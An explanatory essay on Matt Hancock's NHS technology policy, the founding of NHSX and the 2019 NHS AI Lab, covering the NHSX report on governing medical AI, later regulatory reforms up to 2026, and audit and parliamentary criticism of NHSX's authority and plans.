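# Matt Hancock, NHSX and the 2019 NHS AI Lab

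## Hancock's case for a central technology unit and an AI Lab

Matt Hancock was the UK's Secretary of State for Health and Social Care from July 2018 to June 2021. Within fourteen months of taking the post, he published a technology policy for the National Health Service (NHS) in England and set up a central unit, NHSX, to carry it out. In the same period, he announced £250 million for an NHS AI Lab, a set of funding and policy schemes for bringing artificial intelligence safely into health and care. Critics doubted that the government's guidance could make medical AI safe and that NHSX had the authority to carry out the policy. They also questioned funding AI while much of the NHS lacked reliable basic IT.

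Hancock worked in technology policy before he moved to health. According to his official UK Government biography, *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, he was digital minister from July 2016 and then Culture Secretary for the first half of 2018. His first job was at a software start-up, fixing the Millennium Bug.

### Who ran NHS technology before 2019

The NHS in England is more a federation than a single organisation. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, counted 227 trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals and other services) and about 7,000 general practices in its 2020 report *Digital transformation in the NHS*. Each trust and practice is a separate legal entity and collects its own patient data.

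Four national bodies shared responsibility for the technology these organisations used. The health department set policy for the whole system and held almost all the money for NHS IT. NHS England wrote the IT strategy and chose the priorities. NHS Improvement supervised the trusts and approved IT projects with a capital cost above £15 million, although the 150 more independent foundation trusts did not need its approval. NHS Digital, a statutory body, built and ran the national systems that NHS England commissioned from it. A chief clinical information officer had formal authority to act across all of this, but the National Audit Office found that split budgets and unclear responsibilities slowed the work.

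The NHS also had a history of failure with central technology projects. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which tried to install centrally purchased patient record systems in every trust and general practice. It spent an estimated £9.8 billion before ministers decided in 2011 to dismantle it. Some parts survived, including electronic prescriptions, but the detailed care records had serious problems. For three years after the 2011 decision, the centre gave trusts little direction.

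### Hancock's argument

Hancock based his case on the lessons he drew from the National Programme. In *My vision for a more tech-driven NHS*, a speech to the NHS Expo conference in September 2018, Hancock (2018) told NHS managers that they were right to give up on a single national database and on buying one system for everybody. But he said they were wrong to conclude that the centre should set no rules for how databases exchange information, and wrong to let every organisation buy whatever it liked.

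The result, in his account, was a service whose computers could not share data. Some hospitals ran dozens of separate systems, and staff worked at two screens because they had two computers running side by side. His sister, he said, spent days in a coma after a head injury. When she asked her general practitioner (GP) six months later for help getting her driving licence back, the GP had no record of the accident or the treatment. One family's experience proves little about a service of this size, but the auditors' figures are consistent with his account. In 2017 only 54% of trusts reported that staff could rely on digital records for the information they needed, when they needed it.

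His remedy was interoperability, the ability of separate IT systems to exchange data that both can use. The centre would publish compulsory open standards, specifications that anyone can read and build to. "In English: only systems that talk to each other can be used," Hancock said. Any new system NHS organisations bought would have to meet the standards, and suppliers would have to upgrade the old ones. Trusts could otherwise choose their own systems.

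Hancock also thought suppliers too often "capture" their customers: a hospital signs a large contract with one company, stores its records in that company's software, and then cannot afford to leave. Common standards would weaken that hold because a competitor's product could use the same data. Contracts could be smaller, trusts could replace one component at a time, and companies would have to keep competing on quality. A start-up with a new product, such as an AI tool, would know in advance what its software had to connect to.

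Hancock called standards necessary but not sufficient, and said technology was 10% of the challenge and culture 90%. He also wanted the NHS to employ more people who could judge what they were buying, and allocated £200 million to help more trusts follow the Global Digital Exemplars, a group of digitally advanced hospitals the government was already funding.

### The tech vision

On 17 October 2018 the UK Government turned the speech into a policy paper, *The future of healthcare*, known as the tech vision. It has four guiding principles: designers should start from what patients and staff need, protect privacy and security, build for interoperability and openness, and include people who have disabilities, little confidence with computers or no access to them. Inclusion matters because the people with the greatest health needs are also the most likely to be left behind.

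The government set four priorities: infrastructure, digital services, innovation, and skills and culture. Infrastructure included shared standards and better purchasing, while digital services were to be designed with their users. Innovation covered helping companies test products and sell them to the NHS. Skills and culture concerned staff and boards, who would need enough technical knowledge to lead the change and spot what the paper calls digital "snake oil".

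Six architectural principles describe how the systems should work, and much of Hancock's economic argument rests on one of them. It separates the patient record into hosting (the computers that store it), data (the information about the patient) and digital services (the programs doctors use to read and update it). If one supplier provides all three under one contract, a hospital that wants a better program must first move years of records into a new system, which is expensive and risky. The government wanted separate contracts, with the data staying where they were and programs reaching them through an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands that one piece of software uses to request information from another. A hospital could then replace an unpopular prescribing screen without moving the records.

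The National Audit Office pointed out that a market with more suppliers has more pairs of systems to connect, so the competition Hancock wanted could make interoperability harder to achieve. Other parts of government had tried something like the separate data layer and found it expensive and problematic. Strict standards would ease the problem only if somebody enforced them.

AI has a small place in the tech vision. It appears in the introduction as one example of what better technology might do, in diagnosis and in research on treatments. In a few sentences under innovation, the government endorses its existing mission on AI and promises further work on the Code of Conduct, ten principles for developers first published that September. One of the ten case studies is about AI, a system from Moorfields Eye Hospital and the company DeepMind that made referral recommendations for over 50 eye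 diseases with 94% accuracy. Another mentions a chatbot for home carers. The UK Government wrote near the start that "we still need to sort the basics," and nearly all the rest of the document concerns records, standards, contracts and skills.

The UK Government's press release, *Matt Hancock launches tech vision*, promised to phase out any system that failed the standards, but the government was vague about how it would enforce them. The policy was meant to bring order to NHS technology, yet the paper relied on the same divided institutions that had failed to do so before. NHS Improvement would consider compliance when it supervised trusts, NHS England would write the standards into its standard contract, and NHS Improvement and NHS Digital would work together on spending controls. The government would also ask the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, how its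 inspections might reflect the standards.

### NHSX

Four months later, the UK government gave that division as its main reason for creating a new unit. *NHSX*, its news release of 19 February 2019, said change had been slow because responsibility for digital technology was split across many agencies and teams. For the first time, one unit, NHSX, would hold "all the levers of policy, implementation and change".

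NHSX was to set national policy on technology and data, develop and mandate standards, and make sure systems could exchange information. It was also to reform purchasing, set cyber security requirements, oversee shared products such as the NHS App, and ensure that the source code of NHS software was open by default. It would promote digital training and build some prototypes itself.

NHSX drew its staff mainly from the department, NHS England and NHS Improvement, which decided what to build and commissioned it. NHS Digital remained separate and continued to build. In his January 2020 speech *Better tech*, Hancock described NHSX as the "guiding mind" of the reform and said that NHS Digital "serves NHSX". NHSX was a joint unit with no statutory powers of its own, a weakness that the auditors later raised.

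The February release also made NHSX's chief executive accountable to the Health Secretary and to the chief executives of both NHS England and NHS Improvement. In April, the UK Government's *NHSX* release on Matthew Gould's appointment to the post listed only the Health Secretary and the chief executive of NHS England. Gould had been ambassador to Israel and the Cabinet Office's director for cyber security. At the time of his appointment, he was director general for digital and media at the culture department, where Hancock had been a minister. His official biography lists no earlier post in the health service.

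Gould said he would have succeeded if, within two years, NHSX had cut the "crazy amount of time" that clinicians spent entering and retrieving patient information, given patients access to information and services on their phones, and started to build a system in which staff could reach records securely from wherever they were needed. He attached no figures to these goals. NHSX opened on 1 July 2019 to what NHSX (2020) called "a mixture of hope, scepticism, indifference and bemusement".

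### The £250 million announcement

On 8 August 2019, when NHSX was five weeks old, the UK Government's *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence* set out plans for a National Artificial Intelligence Lab, soon known as the NHS AI Lab. The lab would sit within NHSX, which would run it with the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a partnership for getting promising treatments and devices to patients sooner. Computer Weekly reported that the £250 million was in addition to £1.8 billion for the NHS that the government had announced the same week.

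The government said the Lab's work could speed up results from mammograms, brain scans, eye scans and heart monitors, identify people at risk of dementia or heart disease earlier, and warn of complications after surgery. It could also help with running hospitals, for example by forecasting the need for beds and drugs or automating routine paperwork. The Lab would train staff to use AI.

The government promised that, besides providing funding, the Lab would inspect algorithms the NHS already used, to make them safer and fairer and to protect patient confidentiality. It did not say what power the Lab would have to demand access to a company's software, or what would happen to an algorithm that did badly.

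Hancock wanted to give the health service the chance to become "the world leader in saving lives" with the help of AI and genomics. Boris Johnson, who had become Prime Minister two weeks earlier, said the money would help now as well as in the future, because automating administrative tasks would free staff to care for patients. Simon Stevens, the chief executive of NHS England, said that "carefully targeted AI is now ready for practical application in health services."

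The officials who had proposed the Lab were less sure. Writing on the same day, NHSX (2019) described most examples of AI in health and care as "at best, proofs of concept", working on a small scale and under tight constraints, with very few in mainstream practice. BBC News' *NHS to set up national artificial intelligence lab* likewise noted that the NHS was not yet using such tools routinely. The two accounts could both be true if Stevens's "carefully targeted" meant a few narrow uses, such as reading scans. But a shortage of finished products is a reason to pay for testing, and it is hard to reconcile with talk of an imminent revolution.

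### Ambition and caution

Hancock himself talked about both futuristic AI and basic IT, sometimes within a single article. In *Putting innovation at the forefront of healthcare*, a New Statesman article from that November, Hancock (2018) asked readers to imagine a medicine designed with AI for their own condition. A skin patch would deliver it and send back readings, so that the GP and the AI system could alter the dose in real time. A few paragraphs later he wrote, "We have to get the IT infrastructure right first though." He then described infrastructure as a major focus "alongside" faster development of new technologies, so he was not quite promising to fix it first. In the Expo speech he had already told front-line staff that he understood their frustration at "breathless talk of Artificial Intelligence" when all they wanted was a decent working system.

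Hancock made his most careful statement in October 2019, in a foreword written with Baroness Blackwood, the minister for innovation, to *Artificial Intelligence*, the NHSX report on how to govern medical AI (Joshi and Morley, 2019). The two ministers were excited about diagnosis and drug discovery, but they warned against being "blinded by the hype" and thought the field had more than its fair share of it. Much of the NHS, they wrote, depended on old systems that could barely take "the latest update, never mind the latest AI tools". They called for a strong focus on basic infrastructure: connectivity, standardised data, and replacements for systems that could not share information. They wanted technology that had a demonstrable effect across the whole NHS, not only in its most advanced teaching hospitals.

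In the January 2020 speech, Hancock answered the objection that the NHS should not spend £250 million on AI when many hospitals could not install an update. He said he had a lot of respect for people who wanted to fix the basics first, and conceded that a GP whose computer took 17 minutes to start had good reason to be impatient with talk of genomics. But he called it a false choice. He compared refusing to fund AI until the basics worked to refusing to explore space because of climate change, even though much of what scientists know about the climate comes from satellites. He also argued that advanced tools could themselves fix ordinary problems.

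Hancock gave two examples. The first was CogStack, a language-processing tool built by a team at King's in London. Trusts held two thirds of their patient data in disorganised form, as free text, scanned letters or PDFs, which trained staff had to read and translate into clinical codes. Hancock said CogStack could do this in a tenth of the time a human analyst needed. The second was a model that NHS Blood and Transplant was working on with a company, Kortical, to predict how much each hospital would need of blood platelets, which last only seven days.

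CogStack supports his point well, since the tech vision required coded records. The platelet model is a sensible use of AI on an old logistical problem, but it doesn't fix any hospital's IT. Neither tool would have helped the GP with the slow computer. Hancock had shown that some AI could help with the basics, but not that the NHS could afford to pursue AI and the basics at once. In the same speech he committed £140 million over three years to the AI Award, a competition to fund the testing and early adoption of promising tools.

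## What the 2019 report proposed for governing medical AI

NHSX published the 2019 report on 30 October, twelve weeks after the government announced the Lab. In a blog post the same day, *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019), NHSX officials said that people had a right to know why the £250 million was worth spending. They wrote that their research had led them to conclude that the Lab was essential. They were unlikely to conclude otherwise, since ministers had already announced it. The report is more useful as a record of how patchy the control of medical AI was in 2019 and how NHSX hoped to improve it.

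### What developers told NHSX

Joshi and Morley drew on a four-week survey of UK developers in May and June 2019, which covered 112 products. They also used an international search by the National Institute for Health Research's Innovation Observatory, which covered academic papers, clinical trial databases and market authorisations.

Diagnosis and screening were the most common uses, especially reading mammograms, retinal images, X-rays, heart monitors and head scans. The totals are unreliable because the text gives 132 products and an accompanying chart gives 137, and they also differ on how many had European authorisation (45 or 40). Products concentrated on images because radiology departments already store scans in a standard digital format that developers can use for training, while much of the patient record is unstructured or still on paper.

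Developers thought 34 of the 112 products were likely or very likely to be deployed at scale within a year, and 100 within five years.

The developers were much less sure about the rules. Only about half had sought ethical approval at the start of development. Half did not intend to seek a CE mark, the European certification that a medical device meets the legal requirements for sale, most often saying that the device rules did not apply to their product. Joshi and Morley suspected that some were mistaken, because it was often unclear whether an algorithm counted as a medical device. Almost a third were not following the government's Code of Conduct or did not know whether they were. The main reason they gave was that they had never heard of it, although it had been published about eight months earlier.

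In the survey, developers of 81 products said they had assessed their data for bias, 14 said they had not and 17 did not know. The web edition prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 112, the number of products, so they are almost certainly counts. Nobody checked the answers, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful statistical test to a quick look at the data.

### Regulation and "soft ethics"

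Joshi and Morley's central argument is that medical AI needs ethics as well as regulation. Regulation determines what developers can and cannot do, but not whether they should do everything the law allows. To address that question, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors on the governance chapter recommended "soft ethics", in which developers would consider early on how a product might affect individuals, groups and whole populations, so that they could prevent harm instead of responding to it.

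The report includes a good example elsewhere, although it isn't presented as one. Planners in the East Midlands thought AI might predict which women would miss their breast screening appointments, so that clinics could over-book more accurately. They hoped to do this without making the service worse for anyone, and no rule on medical devices obviously forbids it. But if women with insecure jobs miss more appointments, those who do attend would more often find somebody else booked into the same slot. Somebody ought to ask whether that is fair before clinics start doing this, and a device regulator has no particular reason to.

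The Code of Conduct was the practical form of this argument. Under its ten principles, developers should:

1. understand their users and the setting;
2. define the intended outcome and how the technology will help to achieve it;
3. use data in line with the guidelines for its purpose;
4. be fair, transparent and accountable about the data they use;
5. use open standards;
6. be open about the limits of the data;
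7. show what type of algorithm they are building, how they will validate it and how it will fit into care;
8. produce evidence that it works and is worth the money;
9. build in security;
10. define a commercial strategy.

Most of these repeated existing NHS guidance or obligations such as those in the Data Protection Act 2018. Joshi and Morley described the seventh, eighth and tenth as entirely new, and most of the policy work went into those three.

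### A second reader for mammograms

Principle 7 is about explaining the algorithm. NHSX worked with Future Advocacy and other partners on a guide that turned the principle into steps a company could follow. Developers would first identify everyone the product might affect and what each group valued or feared, and would repeat this regularly. The guide then set out five more specific processes.

One of the report's case studies shows what they would involve. In breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and the service was short of readers. The East Midlands Radiology Consortium, a partnership of seven NHS trusts covering more than five million patients, was working with Kheiron Medical Technologies to find out whether the company's deep-learning software, Mia, could act as the second reader. Joshi and Morley did not take Mia through the Code step by step, but doing so is fairly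 easy.

Kheiron would start by describing what kind of model Mia is, which hospitals supplied the training images, how the company obtained them and which women they came from. It could set this out in a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset, and a model card, the equivalent for a trained model. Then it would have to show that Mia worked on images from outside the training data. Kheiron was already running such a study on past mammograms from two of the consortium's sites. It would also tell NHSX early on how it planned to keep auditing Mia's performance.

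The next process concerns the rest of the health service. If Mia recalled more women than a human reader, assessment clinics would need more staff. Joshi and Morley warned that faster diagnosis could leave patients waiting anxiously for longer unless the NHS could also treat more people. Kheiron would then have to explain Mia to the radiologists who acted on its readings and to the women themselves, including how much of the decision a machine had made. If the explanation was too technical for most patients, the company should support a charity that patients trusted to speak for them. Finally, Kheiron would set out how this use of AI had been judged acceptable, for example after talking to patient groups or holding a citizens' jury.

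The list is sensible, and a company that followed it honestly would probably build a better product. Testing is its weakest part. Developers were to submit their software for validation on standardised datasets "as and when these become available", and no standards for validating algorithms existed yet. While NHS Digital and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, were still working on them, a company could largely choose its own test.

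Principle 8 was more specific, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth adopting, had published its Evidence Standards Framework in March 2019. The framework sorted digital products into tiers by function and risk, and required more evidence for the riskier ones. An app that only passes on information needs relatively little. Mia would fall into tier 3b, which includes tools for diagnosis and treatment, so Kheiron would need good evidence on both clinical effect and cost. That evidence would have to show whether a radiologist working with Mia finds as many cancers as two radiologists without recalling more healthy women, and whether the software costs the NHS less than the second radiologist's time.

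Good answers to such questions were rare. Joshi and Morley cited a review of more than 20,000 studies of deep-learning diagnosis, in which only 82 directly compared an algorithm with health professionals. Only 14 of those tested both on the same images or records from outside the original study. Medical researchers traditionally settle such questions with randomised controlled trials, but these are not always practical for software, which is partly why NICE wrote the framework.

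But NICE's framework covered only fixed algorithms, which stay the same after training. It applied to Kheiron's Mia if the company froze the software after training it, but not if Mia kept adjusting itself to each new batch of mammograms. A trial completed in March may reveal little about software that has changed by June. Joshi and Morley answered that separate standards, including principle 7, would apply to adaptive products. Because developers reported on principle 7 themselves, adaptive products would face a weaker check than fixed ones, despite being less predictable.

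### A fair return for NHS data

Principle 10 dealt with what the NHS should get if a company profits greatly from a product trained on NHS data. Companies need patient data to build medical AI, and the NHS holds a great deal of it. The Royal Surrey hospital, for instance, had built a database of 2.5 million de-identified breast images and shared it with more than 50 research groups and companies.

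The Office for Life Sciences, a government unit that works with the industry, proposed that the NHS and its patients should receive a fair share of the benefits and no more than a fair share of the risks. Any use of NHS data also had to aim explicitly at improving patients' health or care, or the running of the service. Nobody had yet worked out what a fair share was, and NHS England was still helping to consult the public on it.

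The more practical proposal was a National Centre of Expertise within NHSX, with lawyers and commercial specialists who would write standard contracts and help trusts negotiate. A single hospital is at a disadvantage against a large technology company, which may do many such deals a year. Most developers in the survey did not know what commercial arrangement gave them access to their data, which made the need for help clear.

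### The gaps between regulators

Eleonora Harwich and Claudia Martinez, who wrote the part of the report on regulation, reviewed the literature, interviewed 40 people and held three workshops. They counted five regulators and four other statutory bodies with a say in data-driven health technology, besides many others with some role. They concluded that there was little wrong with the regulation itself and that the problem was mostly poor coordination.

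The 2019 report identified five "pain points" in the regulation of medical AI. No single body was responsible for the whole process. People working under the rules often misread them, particularly those on data. A few rules were so cumbersome that regulators followed their spirit instead of the letter. Some regulators' responsibilities overlapped or were unclear. Nobody was certain how to regulate some aspects of AI, such as adaptive algorithms.

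Unclear responsibilities had left an especially serious gap: no regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data that developers used to train algorithms, so nobody was responsible for preventing bias. For example, a mammogram reader trained almost entirely on images of white women might score well in a test on similar women and do worse on others, and no official would have had the job of checking the training set. Joshi and Morley recognised the danger and wanted researchers to check whether such tools found cancer equally well in people of different ethnicities. In a separate set of 12 interviews for the report, people who developed, bought or used NHS technology called for "a rigorous anti-bias test", a stronger safeguard than the disclosure the Code provided for.

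This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the regulation itself was mostly sound. Better coordination would help a developer dealing with nine organisations, but it wouldn't make any of them inspect training data if none had been given the task.

Other countries were in a similar position. Joshi and Morley also surveyed members of an intergovernmental partnership on digital health. Only 44% had a national or regional policy framework for AI, and more than 81% said their regulator did not yet cover adaptive algorithms in clinical use.

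### Could voluntary guidance make AI safe?

The case for guidance rests largely on speed. Joshi and Morley argued that innovation would always outpace regulators, and that the Code met the need for something more agile. The dates offer some support for this, since the government published the Code in September 2018 and revised it in February 2019 after feedback, a pace that legislation rarely matches. Guidance can also cover matters that are hard to legislate, such as whether a developer has listened properly to nurses.

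The objection to a voluntary code is that companies don't have to follow it. NHSX was working with University College London on a "Self-Assurance Portal", an online workbook in which developers would answer questions about each principle and see how their answers compared with other people's. This might well have helped conscientious companies, and it would have given NHSX information it lacked. But the plans didn't make anyone responsible for checking the answers, and companies could choose not to fill in the workbook.

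NHSX responded to the survey by making compliance with the Code an explicit expectation in funding applications. That gave it some influence over companies that wanted grants and very little over those that did not. Data protection law also applied to everyone, and device law applied to products that counted as devices. But half the developers did not plan to seek a CE mark, and the Code mattered most for their products even though it had the least backing there.

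A few months later, in NHS England's *Regulating AI in Health and care*, NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, described a "bewildering array of bodies" and admitted that they had not worked out how to regulate machine learning. He saw a risk that the NHS would use unsafe AI, but thought it more likely that patients would miss out on useful AI because clinicians and companies held back until there were rules to protect them. This is a good argument against relying on the voluntary guidance that his own organisation was promoting, since a maker's answers in a workbook give little comfort to a doctor who wants to know whether she may rely on a product.

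Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, later made a similar point in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), saying that AI had not yet fulfilled its potential because of gaps in the regulatory framework. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), ai@cam at the University of Cambridge argued that the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it is a false dichotomy, because much innovation depends on institutions that people trust.

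Supporters of guidance can fairly reply that the law often relies on self-assessment too. Under the UK's device rules, manufacturers of Class I products, the lowest-risk category, declare their own compliance. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many AI products reach the market this way, and regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits as a result. Making the Code compulsory would have achieved little if companies had still assessed themselves, because no body had both the power and the staff to check.

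### What regulators have done since

Gould tried to solve this by getting the 12 main organisations to agree on who did what. At a meeting on 28 January 2020, they agreed that the MHRA would regulate the safety of AI systems and the Health Research Authority (HRA) would oversee the research that produced the evidence. NICE would judge whether a product was worth using, and the Care Quality Commission would check that hospitals and other providers used it well. They also wanted a single point of contact for developers and a shared "sandbox" where companies could test products under supervision.

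The single point of contact now partly exists. The HRA has worked with other organisations on the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website that brings together guidance from several regulators. This makes the regulatory system easier to navigate, though it is still complicated. In 2019 developers were unsure whether building software with patient data counted as research, which would require the HRA's approval. In September 2026 the HRA (2026) was still asking for greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research.

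Governing adaptive algorithms has taken longer. NICE extended its evidence standards to them in 2022, but it only advises on what the NHS should use. The MHRA decides what companies may sell, and in September 2025 it set up an independent National Commission to advise on a new framework. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought the existing framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not measure general opinion, but it does suggest that seven years of guidance had not satisfied those who took an interest.

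The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that regulators had designed their methods for products that change little and are easy to assess once. NICE had left much the same gap in 2019. The Commission wanted the MHRA to let manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance, so that they could update a model without starting again. New products could also get a staged authorisation, which the MHRA compared to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use these products under close supervision until they had a proven record, and monitoring would continue for as long as the products were in use.

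The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reported that the MHRA had promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them. The MHRA was also starting a third phase of its sandbox, the AI Airlock, to test ways of monitoring devices after hospitals begin to use them.

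This history weakens the argument that guidance is quick. The MHRA is now filling the gap on adaptive algorithms with guidance, seven years after NHSX described the problem. Guidance can be written quickly when the body issuing it already knows what to require. This time a regulator with legal powers will back the guidance, and the Commission wants those powers to include fines.

Some products will remain outside device law. HTN noted that the MHRA does not currently regulate AI tools that only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. The agency instead recommends that users think carefully about what they need to deploy these tools safely, which is close to the 2019 approach.

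The principle on biased training data has changed, but it is too early to say how much will change in practice. The Commission treated health equity as a critical part of safety and performance, so a device that works badly for one group would be unsafe as well as unfair. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), its chairs asked readers to consider how every recommendation would affect everyone, not just the majority. Much of the new effort, though, goes into monitoring products once they are in use. Monitoring could reveal that an AI that reads mammograms misses more cancers in black women than in white women, but only after it has missed them, and only if hospitals record ethnicity and somebody compares the results. A check on the training data might have caught the problem earlier, but nobody was responsible for that check in 2019.

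## Whether NHSX had the authority and plans to deliver

Hancock believed that one unit answerable to ministers would end the divided responsibility that had slowed NHS technology. Critics thought he was adding another body to a centre that already had too many. Both sides largely agreed about the problem. Lord O'Shaughnessy, the outgoing health minister, had complained about split responsibilities shortly before the government announced NHSX. Hancock said he had to call many organisations into his office to settle even mundane questions, such as whether the NHS should usually email patients instead of writing to them, which took seven months. HSJ, a trade publication for health service managers, counted about a dozen bodies and boards with some part in NHS IT and accepted that he had a point, but it was less sure that NHSX was the remedy.

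### A looser unit than Hancock wanted

HSJ's *Hancock's 'NHSX' power grab for NHS England work* first reported the plan for the unit in January 2019. Hancock was pushing for more direct oversight of the national technology strategy, which NHS England then controlled at arm's length from ministers. An early plan put the unit inside the health department, under a director general who would report to Hancock. HSJ heard that NHS England disliked this, and the version the government announced in February was much looser. Hancock told the Commons that NHSX would "report jointly to the NHS and to me", according to Healthcare IT News' *Health secretary Matt Hancock announces new unit for digital, data and technology*.

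NHSX was not a legal entity and employed nobody. Its staff stayed on the payrolls of the department, NHS England and NHS Improvement, which had agreed to pool their digital responsibilities. HSJ called NHSX's authority a "derived power", because it would last only as long as those organisations continued to agree. NHS Digital would take orders from NHSX but remain legally accountable to the department and Parliament. Two older coordinating boards also remained, and more than a year later the government had not decided what to do with them.

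The National Information Board was a discouraging precedent for NHSX. A critic writing for HTN recalled that the board had looked set to become powerful under its energetic head, Tim Kelsey, but faded from view after he left for Australia. The critic also suspected that NHSX was simply a "land-grab" in a struggle between Hancock's team and the established bodies.

NHSX had real influence at the centre. HSJ reported that it would approve the distribution of hundreds of millions of pounds and control major IT contracts. HSJ also reported that, by the spring, Gould had taken over responsibility for IT strategy from Matthew Swindells, NHS England's deputy chief executive, who was leaving for a consultancy job. It was much less clear how far NHSX's influence extended to hospitals.

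### The auditors' findings

The National Audit Office published its report in May 2020 but did its fieldwork before the pandemic, so its criticisms concern NHSX's first months, not its response to Covid. The auditors said national governance was still "confused", and pointed out that NHSX had no statutory basis and that its chief executive had two lines of reporting. New governance arrangements were due to start in April 2020, but NHSX told the auditors that the pandemic had delayed them. Several senior people had left the department and the NHS around the time of the launch, and NHSX had not yet filled all its posts.

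NHSX had weak control over the trusts. It was still designing controls on their smaller technology purchases. NHS England and NHS Improvement had a list of approved suppliers, but trusts did not have to use it, and some large makers of patient record systems had not joined. By January 2020, trusts and other NHS bodies had awarded 24 contracts through the list, only one of them for a patient record system. These controls also applied mostly to new purchases. Hospitals typically keep a record system for 10 to 15 years, so one that bought a poor system in 2019 might not have to meet the new rules until the 2030s.

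NHS Digital had identified ten sets of standards for exchanging data, but only three were ready. In 2017 only 15% of trusts said they mostly complied with SNOMED CT, the standard vocabulary for recording diagnoses and treatments. NHSX had no timetable for achieving interoperability, a goal the NHS had set in 1998 and hoped to reach by 2005. The auditors wanted careful planning as well as speed, because earlier attempts had left several generations of the same standard in use at once and a badly planned new attempt could add to the confusion.

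The cost estimate also rested on limited evidence. NHS England and NHS Improvement expected digital transformation to cost £8.1 billion, with £5.1 billion coming from national bodies and £3 billion from trusts. Their first estimate, based on a single trust, was about £16 billion. They then expanded the data to 14 of the 227 trusts and slightly lowered the target level of digital maturity. The estimate fell by half, mainly because they cut the expected cost of infrastructure. The auditors could not verify the £16 billion figure or establish exactly how it had been reduced to £8.1 billion. They also saw a significant risk that trusts would be unable or unwilling to contribute their £3 billion.

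The national technology programmes underspent by almost £530 million between 2016-17 and 2018-19, largely because the work was late, so money was not the only constraint.

### The precedent auditors feared

The auditors worried that the NHS would repeat the mistakes of the National Programme for IT, which ran from 2002 to 2011. The programme had much the same aim as Hancock, which was to let whoever treated a patient see that patient's record, but NHSX would set standards instead of buying the systems itself.

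The Wachter Review of 2016, a government-commissioned study of NHS computing, drew six lessons from the failure. The programme's leaders had focused on technology and neglected clinicians and how they worked. They had imposed standard systems from above with too little regard for local organisations. Staff thought politicians were rushing the work, and its scope kept growing. Trusts felt unsupported despite the large budget. The contracts were unclear and set nearly impossible deadlines. Leaders kept changing, and too few people had the right skills.

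The National Audit Office compared the new plans with each lesson and found that risks remained in all six areas. Clinicians were more involved, and purchasing was more flexible. But trusts would get little national help with installing new systems and retraining staff, which is difficult even when the software works. Every trust was supposed to reach a "core level of digitisation" by 2024, but there was no plan for achieving this. NHSX said it had learned from the programme, but the national bodies had not systematically recorded the lessons.

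NHSX was only partly like the old programme, whose managers had tried to control too much. NHSX had corrected that mistake but now risked having too little control.

### NHSX before Parliament

Gould defended NHSX on 17 September 2020 before the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. He appeared with David Williams, the department's second permanent secretary, and Sarah Wilkinson, the chief executive of NHS Digital. Hancock had called NHSX the "guiding mind" in January. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) records that when the MP James Wild asked who the "controlling mind" was, Williams replied that it might be all three of them, but that if he had to pick one he would pick Gould. Gould said, "If it is anyone, it is me," but added that it was "a team sport".

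Williams made the best case for NHSX. Before 2019, the department and NHS England had jointly decided what technology the NHS needed. Now a single official spoke for both, which Williams called a helpful "decluttering". He didn't think NHSX and NHS Digital duplicated each other, because NHSX was the client that set the requirements and NHS Digital was the supplier that built to them.

Wilkinson, who ran the supplier, was more candid about the overlaps. She said people in both organisations were trying to do the same work, which was inefficient and slowed decisions. Her staff could write software only when a commissioner knew exactly what it wanted, and they had struggled to get that clarity from NHSX and, before it existed, from NHS England. She and Gould had spent the previous autumn and winter agreeing who did what, but Covid then left them little time for questions of organisation. That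 is a fair excuse for the slow progress after March 2020, but not for launching NHSX before anyone had settled the boundaries.

Responsibility to Parliament for Gould's spending was also divided between Williams and Simon Stevens at NHS England. Williams conceded that it might be worth giving Gould more authority over the money, but did not think this urgent.

Gould said he had seen trusts with close to 400 systems that could not exchange data. He hoped for a much better position in five years but refused to give a date for full interoperability. His narrower target was for each of the 44 local health systems to have a shared care record by September 2021, through which different providers could see a patient's information. This was sensible, since doctors could benefit before every old system was replaced.

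Gould also gave the MPs an example of why standards alone would not be enough. Every patient has a unique NHS number, and the rule that staff should identify patients by it was simple and already in force. Many trusts still did not follow it, because converting a system that identifies patients in some other way is difficult.

### The committee's verdict and the government's reply

The MPs reported on 6 November 2020. According to WiredGov's *DHSC and NHS need to move on from their track record* (2020), they concluded that "none" of the essential components was in place: effective governance, realistic and detailed plans, sufficient investment or clear accountability. The government had missed its target of a paperless NHS by 2018 and replaced it with the weaker one for 2024. Two years after Hancock's tech vision, there was still no plan to carry it out. HEFMA's *Damning PAC report criticises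 approach to digital transformation across the NHS* noted that the committee also found confusion over the separate roles of NHSX and NHS Digital. Byline Times (2020) reported that the committee wanted NHSX to account for its spending every year.

The word "none" was a little harsh. Wilkinson had told the MPs that about 87% of prescriptions were already electronic, and in November 2019 only two of the 27 national programmes had a rating worse than amber. But most of those programmes had begun before NHSX. The committee's criticism of NHSX's own plans and accountability was hard to answer, and the government made little attempt to respond.

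Its formal reply came out in January 2021, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2021). The government accepted the recommendations on governance, planning, standards, support for weaker trusts and value for money, and promised the following:

| What the committee wanted | What the government promised | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of each national body's responsibilities | An account of NHSX's role and who was accountable for what | March 2021 |
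| An annual report on NHSX's activity and spending | A report for 2020-21 and every year after | June 2021 |
| An implementation plan | A delivery plan, with measures of local progress | March 2021 |
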